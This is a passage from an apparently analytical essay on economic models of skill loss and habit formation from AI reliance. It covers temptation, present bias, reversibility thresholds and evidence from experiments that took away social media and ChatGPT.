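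The dividing line in this example is at 20% of full skill. A manager with a discount rate of 0.33 would put it at 62%. A trainee with 50% of full skill would therefore become an expert if she chose for herself, but would end up with no skill if her manager chose. Caosun and Aral prove a similar result for their full model, in which a modest difference in patience can determine whether a worker gains or loses skill.

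Caosun and Aral's own numerical illustration is less convincing. It sets β to 0.3, α to 2.5, γ to 1, full skill to 5, and both κ and the discount rate to 0.1. According to the April 2026 version of the paper, workers who start with a skill below about 1.67 rely on AI more and more until they have no skill left. But with these numbers, a complete beginner would get 25 from never using AI and only 15 from leaving everything to it, so a far-sighted worker would learn the job. The 1.67 threshold applies to a worker who gives her future skill no weight. Catrinescu notes that Caosun and Aral have since revised the paper, so they may have dealt with this. The split can still happen to people who look ahead, though less easily than the illustration suggests. The simpler example shows one case, and Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, finds another in a model of a whole economy.

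### How an unused AI can do harm

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who makes her own choices cannot be made worse off by having AI available, because she is free to ignore it. Most economic models have this property. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, ignoring an attractive option takes effort, so having the option can make a person worse off.

The example is a junior researcher. In each period she can do a quick project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long project, which yields more but only in the next period. That later payoff is worth G today, where G is greater than 1. While she is unskilled, she succeeds less often alone than with AI. If she works unaided, she can become skilled and will then always succeed, but she stays unskilled if she uses AI.

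She also pays a self-control cost whenever she turns down an immediate reward. The cost is σ times the square of the gap between the best immediate payoff on offer and the immediate payoff of what she actually does. (Fudenberg and Levine write α for this number, which has nothing to do with Caosun and Aral's α.)

Suppose G is 1.5, and her chance of success is 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI. Without AI, the quick project is worth 0.4. The long project is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, minus 0.16σ for turning down an immediate 0.4. She does the long project unless σ is above 1.25.

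Once AI is available, the best immediate payoff is 0.8. If she still works unaided, the long project is now worth 0.6 − 0.64σ and the quick one 0.4 − 0.16σ. She now ranks the quick project above the long one when σ is above 0.42, so the availability of AI has changed her ranking of two options that don't involve it.

The ranking changes because the cost of self-control is convex, meaning that each extra bit of temptation is harder to resist than the one before. If the cost were proportional to the temptation, the AI would make both unaided options worse by the same amount, and she would rank them as before. She would still be worse off, because an AI she doesn't use harms her whenever self-control has any cost.

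Whether she actually leaves the AI unused depends on her patience. The table shows per-period averages calculated from Fudenberg and Levine's formulas, with σ fixed at 0.6 and G at 1.5.

| Weight on the next period, relative to this one | Value without AI | Value with AI | What she does when AI is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.82 | Long project with AI, stays unskilled |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.82 | Long project with AI, stays unskilled |
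| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | Quick project unaided, then becomes skilled |

The least patient researcher gains from AI, although she never learns anything. The moderately patient researcher uses AI but would have been better off if it didn't exist. Giving it up wouldn't put her back where she was, because working unaided is now more of a strain than it used to be. The most patient researcher resists AI and becomes skilled, but resisting is a strain for her.

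Fudenberg and Levine name four effects, and two of them appear in the table. *Blowing off* means doing the long project with AI, so the researcher aims as high as before but skips the learning. *Reversal* means switching from the long project to the quick one without using AI, as the most patient researcher does.

In *discouragement*, a person aims lower and uses AI. If σ is 1 and the weight on the next period is 0.5, the researcher would do the long project if AI did not exist, but instead uses AI to do the quick one.

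*Encouragement* is the opposite case, in which AI leads the researcher to gain skill. It requires a large delayed payoff, with G above 3.75 at these success rates. Suppose G is 5, σ is 5.5 and the weight on the next period is 0.9. Without AI, she deliberately stays unskilled, because a skilled researcher always succeeds at quick projects and finds them very hard to turn down, while a beginner is less tempted and can work on the long project. Staying unskilled is worth 1.12 a period, compared with 1 for being skilled. AI makes quick projects tempting for beginners too, which lowers the value of staying unskilled to 0.8, so she learns the job. Her position is then worth 0.85, which leaves her more skilled but worse off than she would have been without AI. This result depends on people staying unskilled to avoid temptation, and there are probably few such people in Ruth's office.

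The model assumes that a skilled person always does better than the AI. If the AI is as good as an expert, people have no productive reason to become experts, and self-control hardly matters. The model also assumes that skill, once gained, lasts for as long as the researcher wants it. Fudenberg and Levine give an example without this assumption, in which an unaided worker is skilled in only half of all periods. At the success rates used above, she would succeed 70% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who relies on AI. Even a perfectly patient person who felt no temptation would then keep relying on the AI.

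### Misjudging the gain and favouring the present

So far we have assumed that everyone knows exactly how useful the AI is. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural experiment, found that tasks done with AI can feel shorter than they are because they take less effort. An error like this can undo Ruth's careful trade. Suppose α is really 0.85 in the neutral case but feels to her like 1. She hands over an eighth of her work, as before, and her total value is 9.97, so her mistake does her as much damage as her manager did.

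Ruth may not get much help in noticing if she is losing ability. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users tend to reward AI behaviour that saves effort or makes them feel capable, and that their ratings may be a poor measure of whether they are gaining or losing ability over time. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could improve it in every way Ruth notices while it made her worse at her job.

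Ruth could also judge everything correctly and still fail to follow her own plan. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2002) describes people with present bias, whose discount rate is higher between now and the next period than between any two later periods. A present-biased person plans to be sensible from tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes she wants to put it off for another day. This differs from simply having a high discount rate, which leads an impatient person to neglect the distant future in her plan but not to abandon the plan.

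This can happen in the neutral case too. If Ruth gives the future only 60% of the weight her normal discounting would, she hands over 27.5% of her work, slightly more than her manager would have chosen. By the standards of her own long-run plan, the result is worth 9.93, less than the 10 she would have had without AI. By that standard, she ends up worse off than without AI whenever the fraction is below two thirds. The published abstract of Gruber and Koszegi's work on smoking, *is addiction rational theory and evidence*, calls such costs "internalities", by analogy with externalities, because they fall on the person's own future self.

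Unlike present bias, temptation in Fudenberg and Levine's sense hurts even the researcher who has access to AI but doesn't use it. In the neutral case, present bias hurts Ruth only through the work she hands over. She might be better off if her office removed half of her AI access, but she wouldn't notice losing access she never used.

How badly present bias hurts Ruth depends on whether she expects it. Suppose an afternoon of unaided practice costs her $100 in effort, each week's delay costs $10 in lost skill, and she counts future costs at 80% of their value. Practising today costs $100, while practising next week seems to cost only $88 (80% of $110). So she postpones it, and a week later she faces the same choice. If she always believes she will do it next week, she never practises. If she foresees that she'll be tempted to postpone again, she realises that a three-week delay would seem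 to cost $104 today (80% of $130), so she won't put it off for more than two weeks.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this in *Doing It Now or Later*. When an activity has an immediate cost, a small present bias can severely harm only people who don't foresee their own behaviour. When the reward is immediate, it can severely harm only people who do foresee it, because someone who expects to give in soon may see no point in holding out today. Their model concerns an activity done exactly once, so it fits a decision to connect an assistant to a bank account better than it fits daily use.

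*Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* concludes that, when people repeatedly use an addictive product, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severe harm only if people are partly unaware of them. If that carries over to AI, the risk of severe harm from self-control problems depends heavily on how aware users are of those problems. The closest evidence is discouraging, since *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports that social media users pay little attention to habit formation and are only partly aware of their self-control problems.

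Children are a harder case because they are still developing the abilities they would use to restrain themselves. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, model a present-biased child who accumulates knowledge, discipline and judgement. They distinguish AI use that keeps the child thinking from use that replaces her thinking. If discipline grows through effort, a child who delegates her homework at ten may be less able to stop delegating at fifteen. She also has no earlier skill to compare herself with, so it isn't clear what foreseeing the cost would mean for her.

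### When the loss feels like a preference

An adult may also lose sight of the cost. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose an end point called preference inversion, in which people experience their dependence on AI as something they want. Three conditions must all hold: the person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to an acceptable standard, and discounts or denies the loss.

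The conditions exclude a lot of ordinary behaviour. Margondai and colleagues call it rational delegation if Ruth prefers to let the AI assess claims and could still assess them herself, or if she has lost the skill but knows what she gave up. The first two conditions also fit the models of foresight above. When β is low, a worker who has lost her skill has a stronger reason to use AI than she had at the start, even though her tastes haven't changed, as in Stigler and Becker's account of habits.

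So the denial makes this a failure, and it is also the hardest condition to pin down. Ruth may admit that she can no longer assess a claim but say that this hardly matters. Whether she sees the trade accurately or is discounting the loss depends on how much it does matter, and by now she may be a poor judge of that. Margondai and colleagues argue that AI, unlike older aids, can take over the judgement a person uses to decide whether an aid is serving her well. Writing took over only some of the work of memory, and calculators took over only arithmetic.

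They have not tested this theory. Most people with all three conditions may simply be content and no longer need the skill they lost. But if preference inversion is common, Ruth's satisfaction is poor evidence that she made a good trade. This is a problem for any approach, including Becker and Murphy's, that infers people's welfare from their choices.

### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts differ on whether Ruth is making a fair trade, her manager is overruling her, or she is failing by her own standards. An observer who saw only her rising AI use and falling skill couldn't tell which is true. Showing that she looks ahead wouldn't help much, because smokers with inconsistent preferences also look ahead in Gruber and Koszegi's model. Piccoli and Tiezzi point out that the usual demand equation for addictive goods can't separate a person's short-run impatience from long-run impatience.

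Other behaviour would better distinguish these explanations. If managers are overruling their staff, self-employed assessors with the same tools should delegate less than employees do. If workers know they are present-biased, some should ask for limits on their future use of AI. If the problem is temptation, some should prefer an office without AI, including some who hardly use it. A worker making a reasonable trade-off would refuse both the limits and the AI-free office, but so would a worker with preference inversion or one unaware of their own present bias. To identify these last two, a researcher would have to test how well workers perform without AI and compare the results with the workers' own predictions.

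We also can't tell whether Ruth is being harmed from how much skill she loses. In the neutral case, the manager who wrongs her leaves her with 74% of her skill, while a far better AI, which she chooses freely and which makes her much more productive, leaves her with none.

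## When does reliance on AI become hard to reverse?

Losing a skill is less worrying if people can get it back once they notice. Whether they can depends on the obstacle, and the word "irreversible" covers several different kinds.

Reliance is slow to undo if people who stop delegating to AI regain their skill, but only gradually. At the learning rate used for Ruth so far, practice closes half the gap to full skill in about 2.3 years.

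Reliance on AI is not worth undoing if a person could recover from it but would lose more by trying than she would gain. The complete beginner in the earlier example was in this position, because learning the job was worth 7.5 to her and leaving it to the AI was worth 8. A grant worth six months of an expert's output would be just enough to persuade her to learn the job.

Reliance is impossible to undo if no amount of effort or money would restore the skill, perhaps because the last people who could teach it have died and left no usable record. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument for irreversibility on competitive pressure, so it is mostly about what people would lose by reversing their reliance, not whether they could reverse it.

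### When reliance follows results

The workers in the earlier models looked ahead. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) drop that assumption in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their learner hands over more of her work when the AI does better than she does, and takes some back when she does better.

Let S be her skill, u her reliance and A the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1. The model has two equations:

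rate of change of S = S(1 − S) × [(1 − u)(1 − S) − Δ·u·S]

rate of change of u = k·u(1 − u) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first bracket, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, and Δ sets the strength of this decay. The second bracket compares her errors with the AI's. The number k sets how quickly she changes her habits.

If something such as a school rule fixes a person's reliance on AI, their skill has only one long-run level, provided they start with some skill. With a decay strength of 2 and reliance held at 20%, that level is 0.67, whether the person starts as a beginner or an expert.

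If her reliance adapts, there are two. She may improve until she outperforms the AI and stops using it, or she may hand over more and more until she has no skill left. Between these outcomes lies a saddle point, a steady state that attracts the learner from some directions and repels her in others. At this point her skill equals the AI's, so she has no reason to change her reliance, and her practice exactly offsets her forgetting. Its position is

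S = A and u = (1 − A) / (1 − A + Δ·A)

With a decay strength of 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle point is at a reliance of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With an AI skill of 0.9, it is at 0.1/1.9, or 0.05.

A boundary through the saddle point separates the two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each outcome. Suppose two trainees both start with a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5. At first, one delegates 20% of her work and the other 30%. The boundary at their skill level is about 24% delegation, so the first trainee eventually masters the job and the second ends up delegating all of it.

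The table gives the highest starting reliance from which a learner still reaches full skill. It comes from solving the equations numerically with Huang and Vishnoi's default values, Δ = 2 and k = 3.

| Starting skill | AI skill 0.5 | AI skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 3.5% |

Beginners can build up the least reliance on AI before it becomes hard to reverse. A learner avoids this if her skill overtakes the AI's before her reliance has grown too far, and a beginner has more skill to gain. A better AI takes everyone longer to overtake and makes each step towards delegation more attractive. If the AI's skill, A, is 1, nobody can outperform it, and anyone who delegates at all ends up with no skill.

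The problem also takes longer to notice when the AI is better. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who never uses AI catches up with an AI of skill 0.5 after 0.74 time units, and with one of skill 0.9 after 10.9 units. Huang and Vishnoi prove that any advantage from delegating has gone by then, but a learner who uses the AI may well get better results until that point. Her teacher could therefore wait almost 15 times as long with the stronger AI for clear evidence that something had gone wrong.

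The two-outcome pattern survives in most of the variations tested, which include adding noise to the learner's comparisons, making the AI good at some tasks and bad at others, and giving the learner several skills. If she overestimates the AI, a wider range of starting points leads to the low-skill outcome. If she studies the AI's answers, the bad outcome is milder. For example, when the strength of learning from those answers is 1, the decay strength is 2 and the AI's skill is 0.9, she still delegates everything but keeps a skill of 0.3.

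Nobody has yet fitted this model to real learners. In its good outcome, a fully skilled person uses no AI at all, which is strange because most experts would keep delegating dull work to save time. Huang and Vishnoi note that their measure of performance could include time and effort. But then an AI that works in seconds would have a very high A, and few people would be on the safe side of the boundary.

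### A claimed threshold at 85% of human ability

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a similar model to make a bolder claim. They argue that people keep most of their skill until AI reaches roughly 85% of expert human ability, and that their skill then collapses. The title comes from ecology, where giving prey more food can destabilise the balance between prey and predators.

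In the symbols used above, with K for the AI's capability relative to a human expert, their equations are:

rate of change of S = a(S + 0.01)(1 − S)(1 − u) − f·S·u

rate of change of u = u(1 − u) × [g(K − S) + h·u]

In the first equation, people again gain skill through practice at speed a and lose it through forgetting at speed f. The small constant 0.01 represents schools, manuals and other ways someone with no skill can start to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. The strength of this social pressure is h.

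Park and colleagues simulate 100 people for 200 steps at different values of K. Average skill ends above 0.8 when K is below 0.8. It ends at 0.59 when K is 0.85, at 0.16 when K is 0.9, and at 0.05 when K is 0.95. Random AI outages reduce the loss of skill because they force people to practise. When K is 0.9, average skill ends at 0.35 if the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, compared with 0.13 if it never fails.

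One objection is that people could use the time they save by delegating to become good at something else. In a version of the model with two skills, this works only while the AI is good at one and poor at the other.

The collapse at 0.85 comes more from the simulation than from the equations. In the equations, full skill with no delegation remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. In the simulation, people start with a skill of 0.8 and a reliance of 10%, and chance events can push them over the boundary. With the baseline settings, reliance rises from that starting point under the second equation whenever K is above 0.7, so the threshold would probably move if people started with more skill. The published robustness tests vary the speeds, the social pressure and the share of tasks the AI can do, but not the starting skill. They find thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92.

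### Testing the threshold

The forgetting speed comes from earlier studies in four fields. The last column of this table projects each fitted rate forward, assuming people carry on as they did in the study.

| Field | Decline used for the fit | Fitted rate of loss | Skill left later |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% after 4 sessions | 4.7% a session | 10% after 50 sessions |
| Endoscopy | 21% after 12 weeks | 2% a week | 4% after 3 years |
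| Navigation | 30% over 36 months | 1% a month | 70% after 3 years |
| Flying | 38% over 240 months | 0.2% a month | 93% after 3 years |

Each field supplies one data point, and the model has one free parameter to match it, so it was bound to fit. A model in which skill falls by a fifth and then stays constant would match the endoscopy figure equally well. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits cannot test the model.

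Some of the data points are also rough conversions. In one study, 38% of pilots failed a test of situational awareness, which the model treats as a 38% loss of skill by the average pilot. The navigation figure is an estimate based on a correlation. More importantly for this question, the four studies are used only to set the speed of forgetting, not the speed of relearning, which determines whether a loss is reversible.

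The main statistical test uses PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fit their first equation to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Three shared parameters account for about 95% of the variation, but the equation also needs a separate starting level for each country. Much of the variation in such data comes from some countries consistently scoring higher than others, which the starting levels would capture without any theory of skill loss.

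The timing of the decline is also a problem. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018, and to 472 in 2022. If the fitted speeds are yearly, the equation allows a loss of at most two points a year, even for pupils who delegate everything. That would explain at most 8 of the 17 points lost between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues reply that the decline started before the pandemic and was steeper where internet adoption was higher, but accept that this can't establish a cause. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat the same decline as a sign that simple tools such as calculators do little harm, so they count it as support for their model whether they consider it large or small.

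All of those results predate ChatGPT. The first PISA results from the period of widespread AI use came out in September 2026, and Euronews' *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026) reports a decline in all three subjects. *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, attributes the decline to excessive use of AI, shorter attention spans and a lack of teachers. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, notes that the OECD's announcement mentions AI, digital distraction and socio-economic factors but leaves out Covid. He expects every explanation in the media to be only partly true.

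These results are weak evidence for the threshold. Extending the PISA fit by three years gives a further loss of about five points in mathematics, far smaller than the collapse in the simulation. A shortage of teachers would probably also cause a modest fall.

A better test is what the model predicts should already have happened to adults. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, by expert human scores. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averages 0.86, which is already past the threshold. A less generous reading of its bar exam result lowers this to 0.83, but GPT-4o reached 0.94 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. In the simulation, people eventually lose nearly all their skill when K is 0.95.

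How soon this should happen depends on the length of a step, which the simulation doesn't specify. If a step is a week, the 200 steps that began with GPT-4 end in January 2027, and most heavy users should have very little skill left by late 2026. If a step is a month, they end in late 2039. The endoscopy rate suggests that a step is closer to a week. At that rate, doctors who had worked continuously with AI since GPT-4 appeared would by now have about 2% of their unaided skill. Hospitals would surely have noticed, but nobody appears to have reported a loss of that size in any profession.

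The model has reasonable defences, since most people still delegate only a small part of their work, and Park and colleagues call their benchmark figures upper bounds because tests may overstate what AI can do in practice. But if K might really be 0.7 and a step might be a month, almost any experience up to 2026 would fit the model. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model that has no direct evidence yet. That seems right, and it makes 0.85 a poor basis for policy at present. The slower decline in the flying and navigation studies could still be a problem even if there is no threshold.

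### How much depends on the learning equation

Park and colleagues argue that a society that delegates decisions to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Such reliance would be close to impossible to reverse, but their conclusion depends on a particular assumption about learning.

In both models, the learning term is multiplied by current skill, or by something very close to it. A person who knows little therefore learns slowly, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model a person who knows nothing never learns. Huang and Vishnoi describe their multiplier as a mathematical choice that keeps skill between 0 and 1, and do not claim that people learn this way. The idea is somewhat plausible, though, since it is hard to learn calculus without algebra.

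Caosun and Aral's linear law has no such multiplier, so for a given amount of practice the least skilled people learn fastest. If the decay strength Δ is 1, the bracket in Huang and Vishnoi's first equation simplifies to 1 − u − S, which is Caosun and Aral's law for a full skill of 1. The two laws then differ only in the multiplier S(1 − S) and the units of time.

If we remove the multiplier, there are still two long-run outcomes, and the saddle point between them stays in the same place. The two outcomes come from the second equation, in which reliance follows results. Beginners also remain vulnerable. With an AI skill of 0.5, a decay strength of 2 and learning speeds matched at half skill, a complete beginner reaches full skill only if her reliance starts below about 2%, whereas with the multiplier she never learns anything.

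The multiplier slows recovery, though less than one might expect. Suppose a learner whose skill has fallen to 0.01 stops using AI completely. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, she gets back to 0.5 in 5.6 time units, compared with 2.7 under the linear law, matched in the same way. Her early progress is slow, but it compounds. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes longer, another 10.2 units.

Park and colleagues' equation also allows a faster recovery than their discussion suggests. They put recovery from almost no skill at about 78 time units in one place and about 2,000 in another. At their baseline speeds, the equation gives about 92 units to go from zero to half skill without AI, while a person who delegates everything takes 130 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. If a unit is a year, a decade of complete delegation lowers skill from 0.8 to 0.59, and regaining it would take about 20 years of practice, so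 the loss counts as slow to undo.

Reliance becomes impossible to undo in this equation only if the small constant is zero and nobody has any skill left. Park and colleagues set the constant at 0.25 for an individual who has forgotten a skill and at 0.01 for an institution that has lost one, and find that recovery takes the institution almost three times as long. An individual can take a course if somebody still teaches it, but a profession that has closed its apprenticeships and thrown out its manuals has to work everything out again. Any permanent loss is therefore more likely to be of teachers and records than of one person's ability.

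In these models, the main obstacle to an individual's recovery is that she keeps delegating to the AI. Huang and Vishnoi's learner reduces her reliance only while she is outperforming the AI, which she can't do with little skill. The equations allow her to recover if a broken connection or a strict teacher takes the AI away for long enough. What happens after it comes back depends on how much she delegates then.

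Becker and Murphy's smoker is better off in this respect, because he looks ahead and can quit at once if his best plan changes. A learner with the same foresight could accept poor results for a while to get better ones later, or she might decide that it wasn't worth it. For most individuals, "too costly to undo" is probably the right description, but that can change. A cheaper course would make it easier to stop relying on AI, while a better AI would make it harder.

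### Lower output without a trap

Better AI can also reduce what people produce in the long run without leaving anyone permanently stuck at a low skill level. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, workers move up through skill levels faster when they put in more effort, and move down at a constant rate because they forget. Even a worker who makes no effort has some chance of moving up.

In this model, a worker puts in effort until a little more is not worth the trouble. An unskilled worker with a better AI reaches that point sooner, so she produces the same amount as before but does less of it herself and learns less. A skilled worker may already be past that point without any effort, and if she is, a better AI adds directly to her output. A better AI therefore makes skilled workers more productive but reduces their number.

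The following example uses invented numbers and two levels of skill.

| AI assistance | Output of an unskilled worker | Output of a skilled worker | Share skilled in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 51% | 2.26 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 35% | 2.35 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5% | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5% | 2.57 |

Both kinds of worker are at least as productive in each row as in the row above, yet average output falls between the second and third rows because most of the skilled workers have gone. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the highest level of assistance, the AI does so much that skill matters less, and average output rises again.

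The dip occurs only if skills fade quickly and improving them depends heavily on effort. If people hardly forgot anything, nearly everyone would eventually become skilled and there would be no dip. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* suggests that the dip is more likely for advanced or newly learned skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, than for basic ones.

An unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody's skill changes. Suppose a worker with no skill of her own can complete a task with one unit of effort, but has to decide how hard to work before she knows whether the AI has succeeded. She values a completed task at 1 and avoiding the effort at 0.3. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, she does the work anyway and always completes the task. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the effort is no longer worthwhile, so she relies on the AI and her employer gets a fifth less output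 from her than before the AI improved.

Both losses are reversible. If the firm in the table removed its AI, the share of skilled workers would climb from 5% back to 51%, since the long-run share depends on the current level of assistance and not on the past. The firm would still lose output while the share recovered.

The same model can also produce a population with many experts, many novices and few people in between. This happens when skilled workers are better at noticing the AI's mistakes, so they step in when it fails and keep practising, while novices trust it and practise less. The result looks like the two basins in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but here people can still move from one group to the other. If researchers found such a split in a survey of AI users, it would therefore not show that the novices were stuck. They would have to follow the same people over time, ideally through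 a period without AI, to find out.

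## Is there evidence that using AI forms a habit?

Experiments show that social media use is habit-forming. There is much less evidence about AI use, and it is mixed. Most of the data on AI use couldn't reveal a habit even if users had a strong one.

### What would count as proof

In Becker and Murphy's model, a habit means that delegating more this month makes a person want to delegate more next month. People can remain heavy users without having a habit. Suppose half of Ruth's colleagues write letters all day and hand 20 tasks a week to AI, while the other half answer the phone and hand over two. Even if none of them has a habit, last month's use predicts this month's perfectly because their jobs haven't changed.

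Lasting differences of this kind are easy to find. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing data from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They scored each household by how much of its 2021 browsing was on sites that overlap with what a chatbot can do. A household one standard deviation higher on this score was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so a habit of using it cannot explain why the households' scores differed.

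An experimenter can avoid the problem by randomly assigning some people a temporary change in their access to AI or the price they pay for it. After the change ends, the experimenter checks whether the groups still differ in how much they use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference is likely to come from what happened during the experiment.

Continued use may still not be a habit. Someone who gets a free month with an assistant may keep using it because she has learned that it is good, and she would have wanted it from the start if she had known. The table shows how an experiment could separate these explanations.

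| What the experimenter does | If only lasting tastes matter | If people learn that the tool is good | If use forms a stable habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives newcomers a free month | No difference later | Higher use, which lasts | Higher use, which fades |
| Pays experienced users to stop for a month | No difference later | No difference later | Lower use, which recovers |

Having experienced users stop using AI for a month is the better test, because they won't forget what it can do in that time, though the break may teach them that they manage well without it. Habit and learning also overlap in theory. Becoming more skilled at directing an assistant counts as a habit in Stigler and Becker's sense, but discovering that it works does not.

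Even when a habit is strong, a break from AI may reduce later use only slightly. In the earlier example, Ruth delegated 10 decisions a week and habit accounted for half of them. If an experimenter paid her to stop delegating for two weeks, her habit stock would fall from 50 to 32. She would delegate 8.2 decisions in her first week back, and the shortfall from 10 would then shrink by a tenth each week. Over the first two weeks after the break, her use would be only 17% lower than before. Real people's use varies by far more than that from week to week, so a test needs many participants.

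### Cigarettes and milk

Economists first tested rational addiction on cigarettes, without experiments. Frank Chaloupka in 1991, and Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman in 1994, developed what became the usual test. In its simplest form it fits this equation to sales data:

use this year = θ × (use last year) + βθ × (use next year) − φ × (price this year)

If θ is positive, past use raises present use. Next year's use is in the equation because the smoker looks ahead. β is the weight he gives next year relative to this one, so the ratio of the two coefficients estimates his patience. Cigarette data fit the equation reasonably well, although the estimates are sometimes unstable.

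However, when Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the test to Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. They then ran the test on simulated data and found that false results were likely when consumption changed slowly from one period to the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. Some common statistical choices also made false results likely. They concluded that such data often cannot distinguish rational addiction from consumption that merely changes slowly.

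For example, if sales fall steadily from 100 to 98 to 96, the middle figure is halfway between its neighbours. The equation then fits perfectly with a coefficient of 0.5 on each neighbour, which implies a strong habit and people who value the future as much as the present, whatever actually caused the decline. Gallup's last three figures for daily AI use at work, 10%, 13% and 16%, are also evenly spaced. The usual test will therefore probably find an "addiction" in the growth of AI use, so anyone who runs it should also run it on a product that isn't addictive, such as milk, for comparison.

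In *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi look for a remedy for false findings of addiction, which they note seem more likely with aggregated data. Most published figures on AI use are aggregated.

### The social media experiment

The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is the best model for a test of whether using AI forms a habit. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, all of which participants found especially tempting.

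One randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. During those weeks, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. They already knew the apps well, so learning about them is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap was also shrinking, which suggests that the habit levels off instead of growing indefinitely.

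Participants forecast their own use after the payments fairly accurately, which would be odd if the break had taught them something unexpected. They had also known about the payments for three weeks before they began. A person who looks ahead should start cutting down at once, like a smoker who expects a price rise, but participants hardly did. Their early response was about 12% of what the model implies for people with full foresight, and may have been zero.

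The participants knew about the habit when asked, but mostly ignored it when they used their phones. Economists call this projection bias, which means choosing as if using something today won't change how much you want it tomorrow. If delegation works the same way, Ruth could know that her assistant is habit-forming and still delegate as though it weren't.

Allcott and colleagues also let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits on their apps. Participants couldn't override most of these limits on the spot. Although nobody paid them to do this, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks, as people who know they are present-biased would. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

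Using their model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes because each lapse also increases later use through habit. A simple habit-stock calculation from the payment results (56, 19 and 12 minutes) gives a multiplier of about 1.9, similar to their 2.2.

The 31% figure is less certain than the direct results. It depends on assumptions about demand and about how the habit stock fades, and it comes from volunteers in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. The effect may also differ in size for AI, because people usually open an assistant to get something done and stop when it's finished, while a social media feed has no natural end.

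### Taking ChatGPT away

The closest equivalent for AI is an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

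Two weeks after the long break ended, the people who had taken it reported spending about 0.4 standard deviations less time using AI than the one-day group, as we would expect if using AI forms a habit. But 326 participants shared their ChatGPT usage records, and these showed no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time.

The records are probably more reliable, because people who have just earned $80 for avoiding AI may like to think that they have changed. But the records cover only ChatGPT and only about half of the participants, and they are too noisy to settle the question. If the reported coefficients are differences in logarithms, as the method implies, the margin of error for the number of messages runs from about a third fewer to 40% more. The 17% fall that Ruth's habit would cause is well within that range, so the experiment could easily have missed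 a habit responsible for half of people's use.

Zhao and colleagues included only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who relied on it most. About 26% of the one-day group also dropped out before the end of the main study, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

If use did fall, one possible reason other than habit is that the people who took the long break learned they needed AI less than they thought. Some had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. At the follow-up, the long-break group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives than the others did, although no such difference had been visible when the break ended.

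Nobody appears to have used an outage, a ban, a free trial or a price change to measure how much people delegate to AI afterwards. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 was an obvious opportunity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but measured their output during the ban, not their use of AI after it. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so few Italians would have had time to form much of a habit.

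### Whether one use is enough

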